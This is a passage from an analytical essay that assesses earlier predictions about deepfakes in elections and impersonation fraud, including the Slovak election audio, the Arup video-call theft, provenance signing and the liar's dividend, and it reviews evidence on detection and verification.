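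For the 39 deceptive cases, the two authors estimated that making similar material without AI would have cost no more than a few hundred dollars each, for example to hire an actor or someone good at Photoshop. They also cite a count by the News Literacy Project in which cheapfakes outnumbered AI fakes seven to one in the US election. They conclude that AI lowers the already low cost of making misinformation but does little to solve the harder problem of getting people to see it and believe it.

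Their argument is persuasive for the cases they had. It is less persuasive for the Arizona scenario, because at a few hundred dollars per fake, a thousand local versions would cost a great deal. A list of known cases also leaves out any fake that nobody noticed.

People who expected deepfakes to decide elections often pointed to Slovakia. Two days before its parliamentary election in September 2023, a fake audio clip appeared in which Michal Šimečka, the pro-European candidate, seemed to discuss election fraud with a journalist. Slovak law forbids the media to discuss the election in the final days before the vote, so the clip spread when news outlets were least able to rebut it. Šimečka had led in the polls but lost to Robert Fico, who opposed military aid to Ukraine.

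In *Beyond the deepfake hype*, De Nadal and Jančárik (2024) argue that Fico's victory can be explained without deepfakes. Many of his supporters distrusted pollsters and refused to talk to them, so the polls probably understated his vote. Only 18 per cent of Slovaks trusted their government, and pro-Kremlin websites had operated in the country for more than a decade. More than half the population already believed stories about election manipulation.

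The clip may still have had some effect, and the two authors do not claim otherwise. They point out that prominent politicians shared it and that it seems to have circulated widely on Telegram, where researchers have trouble measuring an audience. The distrust they describe would also have made the clip easier to believe. But the main reason for thinking that the deepfake decided the result was that the polls had been wrong, and their account removes that reason.

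Nobody has produced good evidence that deepfakes changed the outcome of a national election in 2024. Two of the biggest false stories in the last weeks of the US campaign were that immigrants were eating people's pets and that the government was mishandling hurricane relief. Security expert Bruce Schneier told PolitiFact that AI did not drive the spread of either. Krietzberg does not return to his forecast in any of his known pieces from after the election.

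### Harm that the counts would miss

One reply is that deepfakes damaged trust rather than changing votes. Because convincing fakes exist, a politician can dismiss a genuine recording as AI, an advantage that researchers call the liar's dividend. In August 2024, for instance, Trump falsely claimed that Harris had used AI to fake a photograph of the crowd that met her plane in Detroit. A count of deepfakes would leave this out because the photograph was real. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that the problem is serious but leave it out of their review.

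The worry has lasted. Walker (2026), in *AI is making it harder to trust your own eyes this election*, reported before the midterms that experts feared voters would start to doubt what was real, and Bode and Groome describe survey data in which election officials worried about AI's effect on public trust. Both describe concern about harm, but the harm itself would be difficult to measure because Americans have many other reasons to distrust what they see and hear about politics. Warnings may even add to that distrust. Both of Krietzberg's issues told readers that "we can no longer trust anything we see online", a belief that would also help a politician dismiss a real recording as fake.

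Schiff, a researcher quoted by PolitiFact, thought deepfakes had been quite effective at stirring up partisan hostility and entrenching misleading impressions of candidates. A cartoonish fake can do that without fooling anyone, so debunking it would not undo the effect.

Others reply that 2024 was too early. The Munich Security Conference called the impact of AI disinformation that year negligible but expected the risks to grow as persuasive tools improved. OpenAI's more recent reports offer some support for this view. In October 2026 the company said it had stopped Iranian operatives who used ChatGPT to invent seven journalists and tried to place almost 100 fabricated stories with small and medium-sized news outlets. According to *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026), some outlets published them. This gave the operation access to the readers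 of real publications, whereas the 2024 operations had struggled to find an audience.

The midterms the following month were the first US elections in which campaigns used AI advertising on a large scale. By early September, the Wesleyan Media Project had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, with just under $80 million spent on them (*Majority of Ads and Spending Are Pro-Republican*, 2026). By late October its estimate had passed $137 million, compared with $50,000 in the 2024 elections (Shuham, *AI ad mocks Talarico as Bible-defacing radical. Dems bet it will backfire*, 2026). The project says its totals are too low because it relies on news reports, disclaimers and its own viewing to find ads. The totals also include ads that used AI only for scenery or polish, so they are a poor measure of deepfakes.

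The most prominent target was James Talarico, the Democratic candidate for the Senate in Texas. Republican ads made with AI showed him as a radical who defaced Bibles. He responded with an ad in which he walked among televisions playing the attacks and denied them. Another of his ads was labeled "Made by humans, not AI".

Talarico won. *AI-generated political ads didn't sway voters but they're probably not going anywhere* (Javaid, 2026) reported that such ads had failed to move voters and that Republican strategists still planned to experiment with them. His victory alone is weak evidence that the ads failed, because Republicans lost badly across the country that year and he might have won by more without the ads. To measure their effect, researchers would have to compare similar groups of voters who did and did not see them.

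## Impersonation fraud and how to tell what is real

In his article of 5 February 2024, Krietzberg used Lou Steinberg's term "identity hijacking" to connect the fake Biden robocall with a theft, a kidnapping hoax and a comedy recording. The term means the fraudulent misuse of someone's digital likeness. Identity hijackers need only a face or a voice, which many people have already put online, while ordinary identity thieves need account numbers or passwords, which people try to keep secret.

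The definition explains why Krietzberg treats fraud and political deception as two uses of the same capability. Steinberg introduced the term while talking about elections, predicting that AI would "run for President" in 2024 by pretending to be real candidates. A forger can use the same recordings and software to ask for a vote or a bank transfer. That November, Krietzberg returned to the idea in an interview with Masha Sedova, a vice-president at the security company Mimecast. She thought people did not realise how little separated targeted election interference from fraud against ordinary civilians.

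They are right about the tools, but the defences differ. A voter has no code word with the president like the one a mother and daughter can agree on.

Two of the article's cases are also less clear than Krietzberg made them sound. The kidnapping call went to Jennifer DeStefano of Scottsdale, Arizona. The caller demanded $1 million and then $50,000, but DeStefano reached her 15-year-old daughter before paying, according to Inside Edition's *Mom Testifies AI Kidnapping Scam Used Her Daughter's Voice* (2023). Krietzberg wrote that the girl was at home, but Courthouse News reported from DeStefano's Senate testimony that she was out of town for a ski race. The main evidence that AI produced the voice is that DeStefano recognised it as her daughter's.

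The George Carlin imitation hardly fits the definition, since it opened with a voice saying that it was not Carlin, and nobody was trying to trick the audience out of money. The dispute was about who may use a dead man's voice. The podcast's hosts, whose representative had already conceded that a human wrote the routine, settled with Carlin's estate. They agreed to take the recording down and not to use his likeness again without permission, according to Smithsonian magazine's *George Carlin A.I. Imitation Case Reaches Settlement*. Smithsonian says that they fed the script into an AI voice generator, but the Daily Dot reports that their spokeswoman didn't confirm this.

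### The Hong Kong call

The $25 million theft is a much better example. Three months after Krietzberg's article, Magramo reported in *British engineering giant Arup revealed as $25 million deepfake scam victim* that the victim was Arup, a British engineering firm. The Hong Kong Government's *LCQ9*, a written answer to a legislator in June 2024, explains how the fraud worked.

A finance worker in Hong Kong received an email, apparently from the chief financial officer in Britain, inviting him to a group video call about confidential transactions. He suspected phishing, but changed his mind when he saw and heard people he knew. After giving him instructions, the fraudsters made an excuse to end the call and sent further orders by instant message. He made 15 transfers to five local bank accounts. According to Fortune (2024), he discovered the fraud only when he checked with the company.

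Krietzberg wrote that the worker paid "after talking to several senior officers", but the police said that there had been no conversation. The fraudsters had recorded the videos in advance, as AFP reported in a story that Hong Kong Free Press carried as *Multinational loses HK$200 million to deepfake video conference scam* (2024). The employee didn't interrupt his boss while the clips played. Krietzberg cited AFP but left out that the videos were pre-recorded, so a reader of his article would think that the software could already hold a convincing live conversation as several people at once.

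Krietzberg also suggested that it would be more accurate to say the scammers "were given the money", a comment that holds up well. Rob Greig, Arup's chief information officer, made much the same point a year later in the World Economic Forum's *'This happens more frequently than people realize'* (2025). He called the theft "technology-enhanced social engineering" and said that nobody had broken into Arup's systems.

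The case was also rare. The legislator had asked about a study that reportedly found a tenfold rise in deepfake scams in Hong Kong in early 2024. The police replied that they had received three deepfake fraud cases since they began counting them separately in 2023. They recorded 31,843 technology crimes of all kinds in the first 11 months of 2023, according to The Standard's *HK's first deepfake video conference scam involving HK$200 million*. Some victims never go to the police, and others may not realise that a voice was fake, so the true number of deepfake frauds is surely higher than three, though probably still a small share of all technology crimes.

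### Checking what is real

Steinberg told Krietzberg that most defences take the wrong approach by trying to detect fakes. Fakes keep getting more realistic, so a detector that works today may fail next year. People can also make an unlimited number of fakes, but, as Steinberg put it, "There is only one real you." He concluded that confirming a small number of real things is much easier than catching every fake.

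The evidence on detection mostly supports him. The World Economic Forum's *Why detecting dangerous AI is key to keeping trust alive* (2025) says that people identify deepfakes correctly 55 to 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for guessing. A copy of the article carried by ThePrint also says that the accuracy of the best automated detectors falls by 45 to 50 per cent outside the laboratory.

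Recognising the person does not seem to help either. *You Can't Spot a Deepfake?* (2026) measured viewers' brain activity and eye movements as well as their answers, and found no reliable difference between their responses to real and fake videos. Viewers did worst on deepfakes of familiar people, judging only 23 per cent of them correctly. That may be partly because the generators were trained on more footage of famous people, though the researchers think their design partly addresses this. Arup's employee made a similar mistake when he trusted the call because he knew the faces.

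The weak point in Steinberg's argument is that computers check only stand-ins for "the real you", and some of those are easy to copy. AIwire (2025) points out that a deepfake can fool any system that relies on images or video to identify people, including the facial recognition some banks use. Authentication works only if it relies on something a forger can't get from public sources such as YouTube.

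A code word meets that test. Steinberg recommended that families and friends agree on one for phone and video calls, and that companies require a code word or confirmation through a different channel for any unusual payment request. The clips used in the Hong Kong case could not have responded to a request for a code word or to any other question, which is why the police now advise people to test callers with questions. But Senior Inspector Tyler Chan told The Standard that fraudsters pose as supervisors because subordinates rarely interrupt them. An employee will find it easier to challenge the chief financial officer if company policy requires it.

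Confirming a request through a second channel is safe only if the recipient starts the contact. Arup's employee received an email, a video call and a series of instant messages, but the fraudsters controlled all of them. He could have checked the request by ringing the finance chief on a number from the company directory.

This method has also worked best in the known cases. DeStefano avoided paying because she reached her daughter. *Prepared Testimony of Matthew F. Ferraro* (Ferraro, 2026), given to a Senate committee, describes a Pennsylvania lawyer who nearly sent $9,000 in bail money in 2020 after hearing what he took for his son's voice, but stopped when his real son happened to phone. Arup's employee uncovered the fraud in the same way, but only after the money was gone.

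The Hong Kong police also suggest asking a caller to turn their head and watching for glitches. This detection method will probably become less useful as live face-swapping improves. Greig made a rough live deepfake of himself with open-source software in about 45 minutes.

### Signed pictures

People can't verify a photograph by questioning the person in it, so Steinberg wanted camera apps to include "micro-fingerprint technology" that would let social media platforms recognise authentic pictures and detect tampering.

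In such a system, the camera app usually calculates a short code from the image data and signs it with a secret key stored on the device. A platform then recalculates the code from the picture it receives and uses a matching public key to check the signature. If anyone has changed the picture, the codes will not match. Cropping or resizing also changes the data, so a legitimate editing program has to add a signed record of its edits.

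Steinberg said that nobody should trust an image without a certificate of authenticity. He also wanted the government to ban social media companies from accepting deepfakes, and argued that they would introduce controls if they were liable for unsigned ones. He wanted phone and video call companies to be required to know with some certainty who was connected. This rule might have helped Arup, because the fraudsters would have had to pass an identity check before playing their clips.

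The rule for social media is harder to defend. A missing signature doesn't show whether a picture is real or fake, so a platform would have to either use a detector, an approach Steinberg calls flawed, or reject every unsigned picture. That would block nearly all existing photographs, new ones from older phones, and genuine ones that had lost their records. Evidence from witnesses to police violence or war crimes could be doubted because their cameras didn't sign pictures or because they had removed the record to protect themselves. Fortune ran an article in September 2025 on the privacy risks of the technology industry's main standard.

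A picture with a valid signature can also mislead. In August 2024, Kamala Harris's campaign posted pictures that made a Trump rally in Atlanta look poorly attended. The pictures were real, but the photographer had taken them while the venue was still filling up. Joffe-Block (2024), reporting for NPR, says the posts gave an inaccurate impression. A signature would have confirmed that nobody had altered the pictures, and a time stamp might have helped a careful reader, but the posts would still have been misleading.

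Krietzberg raises none of these objections in his article. He had become more cautious by May 2024, when he wrote in The Deep View that provenance tools were "imperfect and unlikely to be usable at scale this year". The dispute over Harris's crowd that summer showed that he was right about 2024.

### Where the tools stand in 2026

Lawmakers have mostly chosen to label fakes, whereas Steinberg wanted to certify what is real. A 2024 California law provides for clear disclosures on AI-generated images, video and audio, and the EU's AI Act has similar requirements. Labels help when the maker is honest, but a fraudster can choose software that doesn't add them, and people may then take the missing label as a sign that the fake is genuine.

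Voice cloning has advanced faster than methods for detecting fakes or verifying where a recording came from. After an impostor used AI to pose as US Secretary of State Marco Rubio, Fortune (2025) reported that commercial services needed only 15 to 30 seconds of someone's speech to clone their voice.

It is much less clear how much money the clones bring in. Ferraro cites a survey by Hiya, a call-protection company, in which 26 per cent of people in Britain said they had received a deepfake voice call within a year. But if good clones are now indistinguishable from real voices, as Siwei Lyu argues, the people surveyed may not have known which voices were clones. Ferraro also reports that Americans told the FTC they lost $12.5 billion to fraud of every kind in 2024. Krietzberg had used a similar total in his November issue, where he wrote that Americans lost "billions" in 2023 just before he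 described voice-clone scams. That total was correct, but it doesn't show how much of the loss involved AI.

Sedova told Krietzberg that there would be "a lot of painful lessons" before governments acted. Her prediction is too vague to be proven wrong, but the law has moved about as slowly as she expected. Ferraro testified in July 2026 that there was still no national law on deepfake fraud. An FTC rule from April 2024 prohibits impersonating a business or government body, but the agency has only proposed extending it to cover impersonating individuals. Existing fraud laws still apply, which narrows the gap.

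One reason to take her seriously is that companies don't seem to learn from each other's losses. In May 2024, less than four months after the Hong Kong police publicised the first theft, an employee of another multinational there joined a video call with a fake finance chief, who told the employee to transfer nearly HK$4 million (about $500,000).

Sedova also hoped that companies would sell protection, and suggested that phone companies could offer automatic deepfake detection for an extra dollar a year. There is clearly some demand, since Fortune reported in December 2025 that a start-up had raised $28 million to stop deepfakes in real time. But such a service would have to keep up with every improvement in voice cloning, while a family can agree on a code word for free.

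### "We can no longer trust anything we see online"

Taken literally, this sentence from Krietzberg's two election-year issues is bad advice, and he did not follow it himself. In both, he told readers to check information against several trusted news sources, which most would presumably read online. He put it better in the body of the November issue, writing that people can no longer trust "by default" that pictures, posts and calls are real.

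Krietzberg's advice is sound. He told readers to hang up on anyone claiming to be from their bank and call its usual number, and to do the same when a relative makes a strange request. He also mentioned family passwords and suggested calling the local government to check claims about voting.

The May issue cited the newsletter's regular quiz, "Which image is real?", as proof that nothing online deserves trust. Readers saw two pictures, voted for one and could explain their choice. The quiz is entertaining but weak evidence, because the newsletter chose the pairs and removed the source and context that a careful reader would normally check. It also rewards people for hunting for visual clues, such as the "subtle crinkles and folds" that one reader relied on in November.

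The same habit can lead people to reject real pictures. When Trump claimed that AI had created the crowd at Harris's plane in Detroit, social media users pointed to distorted hands in a photograph of the crowd as evidence. Hany Farid, who studies image forensics at the University of California, Berkeley, told Joffe-Block that the hands looked wrong because people were sharing a low-resolution copy. He ran the photograph through two detection models and found no sign of AI.

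Steinberg's rule could have helped Trump dismiss real content as fake, because he could have treated a missing certificate as proof. The law professors Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron coined the term "liar's dividend" in 2018 for the benefit that liars get from this kind of claim.

The best evidence against Trump's claim was other people's images of the crowd. CBS News' *Trump falsely claims Harris campaign used AI to fake crowd in Detroit* notes that numerous videos showed a similar crowd, as did photographs by Reuters and Getty Images. This kind of checking, which Krietzberg recommends, established that the crowd was real but didn't end the argument. Mert Bayar, a researcher at the University of Washington, told Joffe-Block that the claim appealed to people who already distrusted the other party. A signed photograph would probably not have persuaded them either.

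Experiments suggest that general warnings can make this problem worse. *The Negative Consequences of Informing Voters about Deepfakes* (Ternovski, Kalla and Aronow, 2022) reports two survey experiments in which warnings did not help people spot manipulated videos but made them more likely to think that real videos were fake. Fraunhofer AISEC's *Deepfake Labels Restore Reality, Especially for Those Who Dislike the Speaker* summarises another experiment, in which participants watched Biden videos labelled as real or fake. They later identified the source correctly for 94 per cent of statements from the fake videos but only 84 per cent of those from the real ones.

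However, PsyPost's *Deepfake videos degrade political reputations* describes a study in which media literacy warnings had almost no effect. There is also no good reason to be more suspicious of video than of other formats. WashU's *Political deepfake videos no more deceptive than other fake news, research finds* describes research in which deepfakes convinced more than 40 per cent of participants that an invented scandal was real, but written headlines and audio were just as convincing.

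More specific teaching may work better. An article in The Conway Daily Sun reports that written information and interactive games about political deepfakes both improved people's ability to spot them. Those skills may become less useful as the fakes improve. Calling the bank back on its usual number will still work, because the customer doesn't have to judge whether the first voice was real.
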